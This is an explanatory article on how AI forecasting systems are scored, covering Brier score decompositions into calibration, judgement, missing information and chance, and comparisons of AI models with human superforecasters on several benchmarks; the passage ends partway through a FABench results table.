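# Calibration versus knowledge: why AI forecasts fail and how to tell the causes apart

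## Two ways a probability forecast can be wrong

A probability forecast gives the chance of an uncertain event as a number between 0% and 100%. "A 70% chance of rain in London tomorrow" is a probability forecast, whereas "it will probably rain" is only a vague prediction. Anyone who collects enough probability forecasts can check them against what happened. Meteorologists have made forecasts this way for decades, and researchers now test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do the same for politics, business and science.

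The questions are usually concrete. In early 2026, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Forecasters say a question "resolves" when its answer becomes known. The OpenAI question resolves yes or no, and questions of this kind are enough to explain most of what follows.

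### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the usual measure for such questions. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the outcome from the stated probability, square the difference, and average the squares over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, 30% to one that does not, and 60% to another that does not:

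(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.49

Dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.163. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Squaring gives large misses disproportionate weight, so the failed 60% forecast accounts for almost three quarters of the total.

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by writing 70%, but writing 90% raises the expected score to 0.25. Statisticians call such a rule "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating exactly what they believe.

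Differences between good forecasters look small on this scale. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, gave four leading AI models the same 1,417 questions, and the best scored 0.131 and the worst 0.165. On ForecastBench, which uses other questions and adjusts for their difficulty, a model released in October 2024 scored 0.117 and one run a year later scored 0.102, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Scores from the two tests are not comparable, but within ForecastBench a difference of 0.01 corresponded to about eight months of progress.

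### The base-rate forecaster and the overconfident expert

A forecaster is well calibrated when the probabilities he states match how often the events occur. In Dawid's example from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, 30% of the events to which such a forecaster gives a 30% probability occur in the long run. Yudkowsky, in *Well-calibrated probabilities*, describes the goal as being exactly as certain as one's information warrants, which even a person with very little information can do.

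Overconfidence is the commonly discussed calibration error. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the observed frequencies justify. For example, a forecaster is overconfident if they say 90% for events that happen 60% of the time, or 5% for events that happen 20% of the time.

The base rate is the share of questions in a set that resolve yes. It was 33% for yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, and it is around 30% on the platform's main feed. People tend to ask about changes, and most changes do not happen by the deadline. A forecaster who knew only the base rate could give it as the probability for every question.

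Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve yes. A forecaster who gives the base rate of 30% for every question is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of those events happen. But near-certainties and long shots get the same forecast, so someone who has to prepare for one particular event learns nothing specific about it.

An expert studies 100 questions, each about whether an event will happen. She gives 40 of the events a 90% chance, and 24 of them (60%) happen. She gives the other 60 a 10% chance, and 6 of them (10%) happen. Her low forecasts match the outcomes exactly and her high ones are badly overconfident, but she clearly knows something about which events will happen.

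| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Says 30% every time | 0.210 |
| Expert, saying 90% and 10% | 0.186 |
| Same expert, saying 60% and 10% | 0.150 |
| Same expert, saying 100% and 10% | 0.214 |

The expert beats the base-rate forecaster even though her high forecasts are off by thirty percentage points. She could also do much better without learning any new facts. Anyone who has her track record can replace each future 90% with 60%, a correction called recalibration. It takes almost no effort, but it works only as long as her habits stay the same. The base-rate forecaster can improve only by learning about the individual cases, because he gives them all the same probability and recalibration would just replace that number with another.

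The last row shows that if the expert had rounded her 90% up to 100%, she would have scored slightly worse than the man who knows nothing. They would then appear next to each other on a leaderboard with almost identical scores, though their faults are opposite. Only a formula that splits the score into parts would reveal the difference.

Among the four models, the agent running on xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta was the best calibrated and the least accurate, so a buyer who chose on calibration alone would have picked the weakest forecaster. Its forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones roughly half as well as those of the most accurate agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Liptay and colleagues therefore overstate the case a little when they compare it to a meteorologist who always announces London's base rate for rain and never looks at a radar. Technical failures also kept Grok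 from answering 117 of the questions.

### What a single miss shows

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI then solved one. The 5% forecast may have been a blunder, but the outcome alone cannot establish that.

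Events with a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. A calibrated forecaster who makes hundreds of 5% forecasts will see many of those events happen, and if none do, the forecasts were too high. Calibration compares a stated probability with how often such events happen, so a single outcome cannot show that a forecast was wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%.

A single miss is some evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance, a rival gives it 50%, and it happens. The outcome favours the rival's forecast by ten to one on that question, but it doesn't establish whether the first forecaster's other 5% forecasts come true 5% of the time.

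Poor calibration quickly becomes easier to detect with more cases. If a calibrated forecaster says 90% about ten unrelated events, six or fewer of them will happen only about once in eighty such sets, so a record of six out of ten is already suspicious. This calculation assumes that the events are unrelated. Ten forecasts about one war can all fail because of one surprise, and then they amount to little more than one miss. The same caution applies to Alexander's wider complaint that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A run of misses in one direction is better evidence than the Millennium forecast alone, but the misses have a common subject and possibly a common cause. Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem there.

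Repeating a forecast does not show why it missed. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The pages the agent could search may have lacked the critical fact, or the question may have been too hard for it. The forecast may also have been excellent, with the less likely outcome happening, as it should one time in five when a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance. Liptay and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right, since all eight forecasts of an event are checked against the same outcome.

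### Testing on the future and on the past

Judging calibration therefore takes many resolved questions, and testers can get them in two ways. The first is to ask about the future and wait, as ForecastBench does. Epoch AI notes that this removes the risk that the outcomes were in a model's training data, because nobody knows them when the models answer. The drawback is the delay, since developers have often released newer models by the time the questions resolve.

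The alternative is a backtest, in which a tester asks the model about events that have already resolved and shows it only material published before a chosen date. Scores are available immediately, and the tester can repeat the test with another model. But backtests are also prone to cheating, most of it accidental.

One source of leakage is the model's own memory. Every language model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model whose cutoff falls after the event may recall the answer. Liptay and colleagues used questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that December, and restricted their main comparison to models with earlier cutoffs. When they tried Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, its forecasts appeared to draw on later knowledge.

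Search can also leak later information, because an old web page may have been updated since, or a search engine may return an article from the following month. Liptay and colleagues stored about 10,100 pages per question in advance and let the agents search only those. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a more flexible set-up that screens live web pages against a chosen date, so testers can build questions for any past date its news archive covers. Screening still misses some leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that after four layers of filtering, about 1.5% of the retained search results leaked later information, and even one such result can be enough to give away an answer.

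### How good AI forecasters are now

The most direct comparison with people comes from FutureEval, the Metaculus tournament series in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. Metaculus picks the professionals for their track records, and in the spring season it hid their forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the team of ten professionals.

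Metaculus calculates these points from a logarithm, so they are not Brier points. When a question resolves yes, it divides the bot team's probability by the professionals', takes the natural logarithm and multiplies by 100. A gap of 0.26 points is equivalent to the professionals giving the actual outcome 70% and the bots giving it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20.03 points, equivalent to 70% against about 57%. By spring 2026 it was 1.25 points.

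The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This does not prove the teams were equal, since the test could have missed a real but modest difference. The best individual professionals still have an edge over the best bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals hold six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The bot team's result also depends on which bots are included, as a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

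Results from ForecastBench support the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction platforms. The institute had earlier extrapolated that parity would come in November 2026, with a wide range on either side.

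The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, however, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It has filled the gap since then by statistical extrapolation, which it concedes grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients and so has a stake in the comparison, objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and revise. It also suspects that some AI systems rely on market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

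Those are fair objections to ForecastBench. The first applies less to FutureEval, where the professionals answer fresh questions each season and can discuss them with one another. Together, the results put the best AI systems about level with the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months. But the experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a given party won an election.

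AI forecasters can match the best humans and still make many errors. de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thinks they are close to human performance, which he doubted a year earlier. Among their remaining flaws, he says, they cannot read some web pages, are too confident in their own reasoning, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. Researchers disagree about which kind of flaw does the most damage. Some argue that the systems mostly fail because they never found public facts that would have changed the forecast. Others argue that the systems often have a fair idea of which events are likelier but assign them the wrong probabilities. A third group argues that the systems already had the decisive facts and drew the wrong conclusion from them.

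## How a forecasting score divides into calibration, knowledge and chance

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard formula for splitting a Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). It has separate terms for miscalibration, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the uncertainty of the questions.

Forecasters A and B answer the same 100 questions, of which 40 resolve yes. A gives 50 of the events a 90% chance, and 30 of them happen. She gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 10 of them happen. B gives every event the base rate of 40%. B's Brier score is 0.24 and A's is 0.25, so B ranks higher. Yet the events that A thought likely happened three times as often as the ones she thought unlikely.

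### Murphy's identity

Put all the questions with the same stated probability in one group. For each group, write p for the stated probability, f for the fraction of its events that happened, and w for the group's share of all the questions. Write b for the base rate. Murphy's identity is

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance

where, with Σ meaning a sum over the groups,

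calibration error = Σ w(p − f)²

resolution = Σ w(f − b)²

outcome variance = b(1 − b)

Resolution has a minus sign because it improves the score. The outcome variance is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, and it equals the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

The proof starts inside a single group. A forecast misses its outcome y (1 or 0) by p − y, which equals (p − f) + (f − y). Squaring this gives (p − f)², (f − y)² and a cross term, 2(p − f)(f − y). The cross term averages to zero, because f is the average of y within the group. The average of (f − y)² is f(1 − f), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that occurs with frequency f. The group's average squared error is therefore

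(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

Averaging (p − f)² over the groups gives the calibration error. Averaging f(1 − f) gives b − Σ wf², because the groups' frequencies average to the base rate, b. For the same reason, Σ w(f − b)² equals Σ wf² − b². Substituting Σ w(f − b)² + b² for Σ wf² turns b − Σ wf² into b(1 − b) − Σ w(f − b)², which is the outcome variance minus the resolution.

For forecaster A the terms are

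calibration error = 0.5(0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.5(0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.05

resolution = 0.5(0.6 − 0.4)² + 0.5(0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04

outcome variance = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, saying 90% and 10% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| B, saying 40% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| A recalibrated, saying 60% and 20% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

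A forecaster scores better than the base rate only if her resolution is larger than her calibration error. A's calibration error exceeds her resolution by 0.01, and most of that error comes from her 90% forecasts. With recalibrated forecasts she would score 0.20, which is much better than B's score. A knows more than B, although B has the better score before recalibration.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, calculates the same terms by comparing scores. A's original forecasts score 0.25, her recalibrated forecasts 0.20 and the base rate 0.24. The calibration error is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, and the resolution is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. This method also works for other scoring rules, and it allows a benchmark that is harder to beat than the base rate. In Siegert's example of European summer temperatures, which have a rising trend, the measured resolution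 fell by almost half when he replaced the long-run average with a forecast based on the previous summer.

Calibration error can change while knowledge stays about the same. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preprint from November 2026, 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. They practised with predictions from a neural network that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. One group saw cautious probabilities that understated the network's accuracy. That group's calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while it hardly changed in the groups that saw well-calibrated probabilities or plain yes-or-no answers. The first group's resolution rose by 0.010, not clearly more than in the other two. These participants had mainly learned to give less extreme numbers.

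### How the grouping affects the result

Murphy's identity is exact only if every forecast in a group has the same stated probability. AI systems often give numbers such as 37% or 62%, so testers usually merge nearby forecasts into bins, for example everything between 30% and 40%. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that binning adds two terms, one for the spread of the forecasts inside each bin and one for how closely those forecasts vary with the outcomes. They tested this on forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures that had a Brier score of 0.19. With few bins, the sum of the usual three terms exceeded the actual score by as much as 25%.

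Leaving the forecasts unmerged can be worse. If someone picks a different random probability for each of the 100 questions, every group contains a single question, so f is always 0 or 1. The resolution is then 0.24, the highest possible value and the same as a forecaster with perfect knowledge would get. If he guesses at random among only ten values, using each equally often, his expected resolution is still about 0.022. With two values it is about 0.002, so A's 0.04 is unlikely to be luck.

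Bröcker points out in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* that splitting the score of a sample gives too optimistic an estimate of what recalibration could achieve. A's recalibrated score of 0.20 is likewise too optimistic, because the correction is fitted to the outcomes of the same questions it is scored on. A fair test would fit the correction on A's earlier forecasts and apply it to later ones, where the gain would probably be somewhat below 0.05.

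### Calibration without knowledge

Forecaster B knew only that 40% of the questions would resolve yes, but a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who can choose his probabilities partly at random can bring them as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, whatever events occur, even if an opponent chooses the events to make him look bad.

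The forecaster needs the randomness. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes an opponent who hears each forecast and makes the event happen only if the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster is then always wrong by at least 50 percentage points. The same happens to a forecaster who follows a fixed rule, because the opponent can work out each forecast in advance. The opponent can't guarantee these errors if the forecaster draws each forecast at random and the opponent has to act before seeing it.

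Hart (2015) outlines a short proof in lecture slides, using a forecaster who wants a small calibration error and a "rainmaker" who controls the weather and wants a large one. The forecaster chooses from a fixed list of probabilities, such as 0%, 1%, 2% and so on, and the number of days is fixed, so the game is finite. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, he could calculate the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest number on the list. Over enough days, his calibration error would be tiny, whichever strategy the rainmaker had chosen. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, then implies that a single randomised strategy keeps the error just as small, on average, against all of the rainmaker's strategies. The forecaster can follow it without knowing anything about the weather.

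*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) concludes that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. In its example, it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones, has a calibration error of 1/16 but separates wet days from dry ones perfectly. Foster and Hart describe forecasting as sorting days into bins and then labelling each bin with a number. Recalibration corrects the labels but doesn't improve the sorting, which is where the expertise lies.

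They also prove that a simple rule can correct the stated probabilities while the forecasts are still coming in. The rule replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that had the same forecast. For example, a forecast of 70% becomes 40% if it rained on 40% of the earlier "70%" days. In the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's calibration error, whatever the weather. The guarantee can be weak if the forecaster's habits change. Suppose her 70% forecasts come true 40% of the time in one year and 100% of the time in the next, with equally many forecasts in both years. Over the whole record they come true 70% of the time, so her calibration error is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

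Papers on this subject use "refinement" with conflicting meanings. Foster and Hart use it for the error that remains after recalibration, so lower is better, and A's refinement is 0.20. The paper on the BTF-2 forecasting benchmark uses it for resolution, so higher is better, and A's would be 0.04. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) uses it for the variance of the stated probabilities, which is 0.16 for A. Many authors also use "reliability" for calibration error, so a forecaster with high reliability in that sense is badly calibrated.

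### Four sources of error

After recalibration, A's score is 0.20, and Murphy's identity does not explain why. She may have missed public facts that would have separated the questions further, or she may have had them and failed to see what they implied. Or the remaining uncertainty may have been impossible to remove at the time.

*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients, 60% of whom have it. Half the group might have records that make cancer certain, while the other half have records that imply a risk of only 20%. The model's figure is then 40 percentage points away from the risk implied by each patient's records, and the average squared gap is 0.16. Statisticians call this the grouping loss, the error from giving the same probability to cases that the available data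 could have told apart. *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) had already separated grouping loss from calibration error and from the loss that no model could avoid with the same data. It also includes a four-term version, which differs from the four parts below because it splits calibration error in two.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, give a general rule for dividing a score when several levels of information are nested, meaning that each level includes everything in the one before. Applied to forecasting, the rule needs four probabilities for each question:

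- S is the probability that the forecaster states.
- C is the fraction of events that happen among all the questions to which she gives S. Perfect recalibration would replace S with C.
- Q is the probability that follows from all the facts she had.
- P is the probability that follows from every fact that was public at the time.

With Y for the outcome, 1 or 0, the Brier score is the sum of four average squared distances:

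Brier score = average (S − C)² + average (C − Q)² + average (Q − P)² + average (P − Y)²

There are no cross terms, for the same reason as in Murphy's identity. Among questions with the same S, the average of Q is C. Among questions where she had the same facts, the average of P is Q. Among questions with the same public record, the average of Y is P. The differences at each step therefore average to zero, leaving only the squared terms.

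| Part of the score | Squared distance between | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | S and C | Recalibration |
| Judgement loss | C and Q | Better reasoning from the same facts |
| Missing information | Q and P | New facts |
| Chance | P and Y | Nothing, at the time of the forecast |

Judgement loss is the grouping loss with respect to the facts the forecaster had. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado set the last level of information at the true state of the world. The public record is more practical for forecasting, but using it means that secrets count as chance. If a government has already secretly decided to devalue its currency, an outside forecaster's error on that question counts as chance, even though a few officials know the answer.

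The four parts can differ while Murphy's three terms stay the same. Suppose that, of the 50 events to which A gave 90%, 25 are of a kind that happens 80% of the time and 25 are of a kind that happens 40% of the time. Of the 50 to which she gave 10%, 25 are of a kind that happens 40% of the time and 25 are of a kind that never happens. The observed frequencies in her two groups are still 60% and 20%. Suppose also that a forecaster could learn each event's kind from one set of reports, and that no other information would help predict the events.

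| What happened to the reports | Calibration error | Judgement loss | Missing information | Chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A read them and overlooked the difference | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| They were public, but A never found them | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Nobody had written them yet | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A's forecasts and outcomes are the same in every row, so no calculation from them alone can show which row is true. Because nobody observes Q or P directly, a tester has to estimate them another way, for instance by changing what the forecaster reads.

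### What recalibration, reasoning and new facts can do

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the best possible replacement for a stated probability is C, so even perfect recalibration removes only the calibration error. Recalibration gives all of A's 90% questions the same new number, so it can't separate out the 25 that should have been given 80%. A careless correction can also remove knowledge. If someone noticed only that A's forecasts were too extreme and replaced them all with 40%, she would lose her resolution along with her calibration error and score the same as B.

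A can find those 25 questions by reasoning better, provided she has the reports. But her score won't necessarily improve, because she may also become more overconfident. The extra calibration error can then outweigh what she gained by telling the kinds of question apart, as it does in her comparison with B.

New facts reduce missing information, but they improve the forecast only if the forecaster uses them. Suppose A finds the reports but leaves her forecasts unchanged. Her score stays at 0.25, but 0.04 of it now counts as judgement loss instead of missing information. The same thing happens when an AI agent opens a page that should have settled a question, then gives the same answer it would have given without the page. A tester who looks only at the score might wrongly conclude that the page contained nothing useful.

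The division therefore depends on what counts as having a fact. If an agent reads a headline in its search results but skips the article, the article's contents are missing information, although skipping it may well have been bad judgement. Facts from a model's training are harder to classify, since a model may recall a fact when answering one question but not when answering another. Anyone who reports the size of the two parts has to choose a boundary between them, and different choices can give different figures for the same forecasts.

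How much of an outcome counts as chance also depends on when the forecast is made. A week before an election, a forecaster can use polls that did not exist six months earlier, so some of what was chance then is now available information. Comparing two forecasters is therefore fair only if they answer at about the same time.

Averaging several forecasters is another common remedy, and it can replace error from missing knowledge with error from poor calibration. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and two people forecast whether both will land heads. Each person sees a different coin. Each says 50% after seeing heads and 0% after seeing tails, so both are calibrated, and each has an expected Brier score of 0.125. Their average forecast is 50% if both coins landed heads, 25% if one did, and 0% if neither did. The average has a better expected score, about 0.094, but it is badly calibrated,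 because its 50% forecasts always come true and its 25% forecasts never do. Together the two people knew how both coins landed, and recalibrating their average would bring the score down to zero. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make the general point that combining calibrated forecasts usually does not produce a calibrated one.

### Bias, information and noise

Psychologists who study human forecasters have divided the errors differently. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposed the BIN model, and illustrates it with forecasts of the chance that two coin tosses both land heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 25%. One who sees the first toss should say 50% if it lands heads and 0% if it lands tails, so her forecasts vary because she has information. One who sees neither toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%,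 which is bias. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also says 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise because it has no connection with the outcome.

The full model represents each event by the sum of all the signals that bear on it, including signals that will appear only later. The event happens if the sum is above zero. Each forecaster interprets the sum, and the model converts that interpretation into a probability. Bias is the difference between the average interpretation and the average sum. Information is the covariance between the interpretation and the sum, or how far they rise and fall together. Noise is the variance in the interpretation that remains after subtracting this covariance. Satopää and colleagues have to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew about them would correct for them, and the researchers could then no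 longer separate bias, information and noise using the data.

They applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that took part in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. The main analysis used forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The project had given some participants a tutorial in probability, put some into teams, and each year moved the top 2%, the superforecasters, into elite teams. The model estimates how much each change contributed to the better scores, as a percentage of the first group's expected score:

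| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 and 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction contributed the most in every comparison, even for the tutorial, which the project had designed to reduce bias. Satopää and colleagues also estimated how much the first group in each comparison would gain from perfect forecasting. Eliminating noise would lower the Brier score by roughly 50%, while eliminating bias and supplying full information would each lower it by roughly 25%. They conclude that superforecasters' accuracy comes more from avoiding random error than from reading the news with unusual insight. However, the superforecasters were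 chosen for their earlier good results, so that comparison was not a randomised experiment.

These percentages come from a fitted model and do not exactly match the observed scores. In the superforecaster comparison they add up to 47%, whereas the actual score fell by nearly 60%. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise estimate could include systematic effects that the model leaves out, although the model recovered the true values fairly well when they tested it on simulated data. The estimates also depend on the order in which one removes bias, noise and lack of information, so the researchers average over all six orders.

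Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, because random errors push forecasts too far towards 0% and 100%, so their noise figure doesn't measure poor judgement alone. In their coin example, a forecaster sees two tosses and believes that both count, when only one does. He says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise, and his expected Brier score is 0.25. Someone who saw only the toss that counts would score 0.125, so noise worsens his score by 0.125. About 0.083 of that is calibration error, because the events he calls certain happen half the time and the ones he calls impossible happen one time in six. The remaining 0.042 is judgement loss. Recalibration would therefore remove two thirds of the loss from noise, without making him any better at recognising which toss matters.

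BIN's "information" also differs from missing information. The model measures it against complete knowledge of the outcome, including signals that nobody could have had 30 days earlier, so the 25% gain from full information includes part of what counts as chance in the four-part division. A forecaster can also raise her BIN information by making fuller use of facts she already has.

That last possibility matters for the model's first use on AI systems trained to forecast. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Satopää, trained five versions of the language model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved news questions. They rewarded each version using a different strictly proper scoring rule. Every version then answered the same 965 new questions, given the same summaries of news articles from before the forecast date.

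All five improved on the untrained model. The versions trained with the Brier score and with the logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more heavily, reached almost the same accuracy. The table also gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and the estimated contributions of bias, information and noise to the improvement:

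| Training | Brier score | ECE | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | – | – | – |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

Reduced bias contributed most to the improvement in all five versions. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suited a test where only 28.5% of the questions resolved yes. Recalibration could probably have achieved much of this reduction in bias without any training. Of the two versions in the table, the one trained on the Brier score got the rest of its gain mainly from increased information, while the one trained on the logarithmic score got it mainly from reduced noise.

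Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with each rule. The small difference in accuracy reversed, with average Brier scores of 0.1651 for the logarithmic rule and 0.1662 for the Brier rule, but the Brier-trained models still had both more information and more noise. On average, models trained with the two rules were equally good at ranking events that happened above events that did not. This fits the BIN result if the Brier-trained models' extra noise roughly offset their extra information. In that case, the two would be about equally accurate after recalibration, and the BIN difference would matter mainly to someone who can reduce the noise by averaging many forecasts. The experiment used one language model and one set of questions, so other systems may respond differently.

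All the versions read the same summaries, and none could search for more articles. The gain that BIN attributes to information therefore cannot have come from finding new facts. It belongs to judgement in the four-part division, because the trained models made better use of what they already had.

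## The view that AI forecasts fail for lack of information

On 27 June 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI would release its Grok 4 model just after 4 July. On a prediction market, where people bet on future events, the implied chance of a release before the end of the year jumped to 95–99%. The training data of OpenAI's o3 model end in May 2024, so it would have had to search for the announcement, because recalibration and careful reasoning would not have supplied it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, uses the episode to show how much a forecast can depend on one piece of news.

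People who hold the information view think that most AI forecasting errors come from missing information, and that the models otherwise reason well enough. If so, the main remedy is retrieval, which means finding documents and giving them to the model before it answers.

### From news summaries to agents that search

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 14 language models, without search, on questions from forecasting platforms. Most did about as badly as always answering 50%, or worse. The best, a version of GPT-4, had a Brier score of 0.208. The researchers suspected that the models needed recent and detailed context, so they built a system that split each question into sub-questions, searched the news for each one, dropped irrelevant articles and summarised the rest. The system scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined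 forecasts of the platforms' human users. The researchers had also trained one of the system's models on successful earlier forecasts, so search accounts for only part of the improvement.

Other early studies found no benefit from search. According to *AIA Forecaster*, the search was often too crude. On one set of questions, a model scored 0.123 without search, 0.122 with a weak search engine and three queries fixed in advance, and 0.114 with a better engine and the freedom to choose its own queries and follow up on the results. Some testers had also shown their models market prices, which already reflect much of the news. On questions taken from prediction markets, the price alone closed about 42% of the gap between a model without search and one with good search.

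*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) found that extra reasoning did not make up for missing facts. Six models answered 58.7% of questions correctly from memory, and 56.6% when they also had to map out the possible causes of each event, still without documents. With search, they answered 68.8% correctly.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a much larger gap. The forecasting model EF-8B was right 86–94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26–33% when they did not. But journalists are more likely to name the eventual winner in advance when the outcome is easy to foresee, so the gap overstates what better search could add.

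### FABench

The strongest recent evidence for the information view comes from FABench, a question set that *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* introduced in October 2026. Models had to answer its 287 yes-or-no questions as if it were 1 July 2026. The questions cover nine domains, including finance, health, politics and sport. One asks whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter.

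Eight models answered the questions in four settings:

- no tools at all
- an archive of about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all in versions from before 1 July
- live web search, with another model withholding pages that contained later information
- the archive and the screened web search together

An agent could make up to 100 searches and page reads per question. The results use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The base rate was 62%, and a constant forecast at that rate would score about 51.5.

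| Model | No tools | Archive | Screened web | Both | Pages read per question (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 2.3 |
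| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 0.6 |

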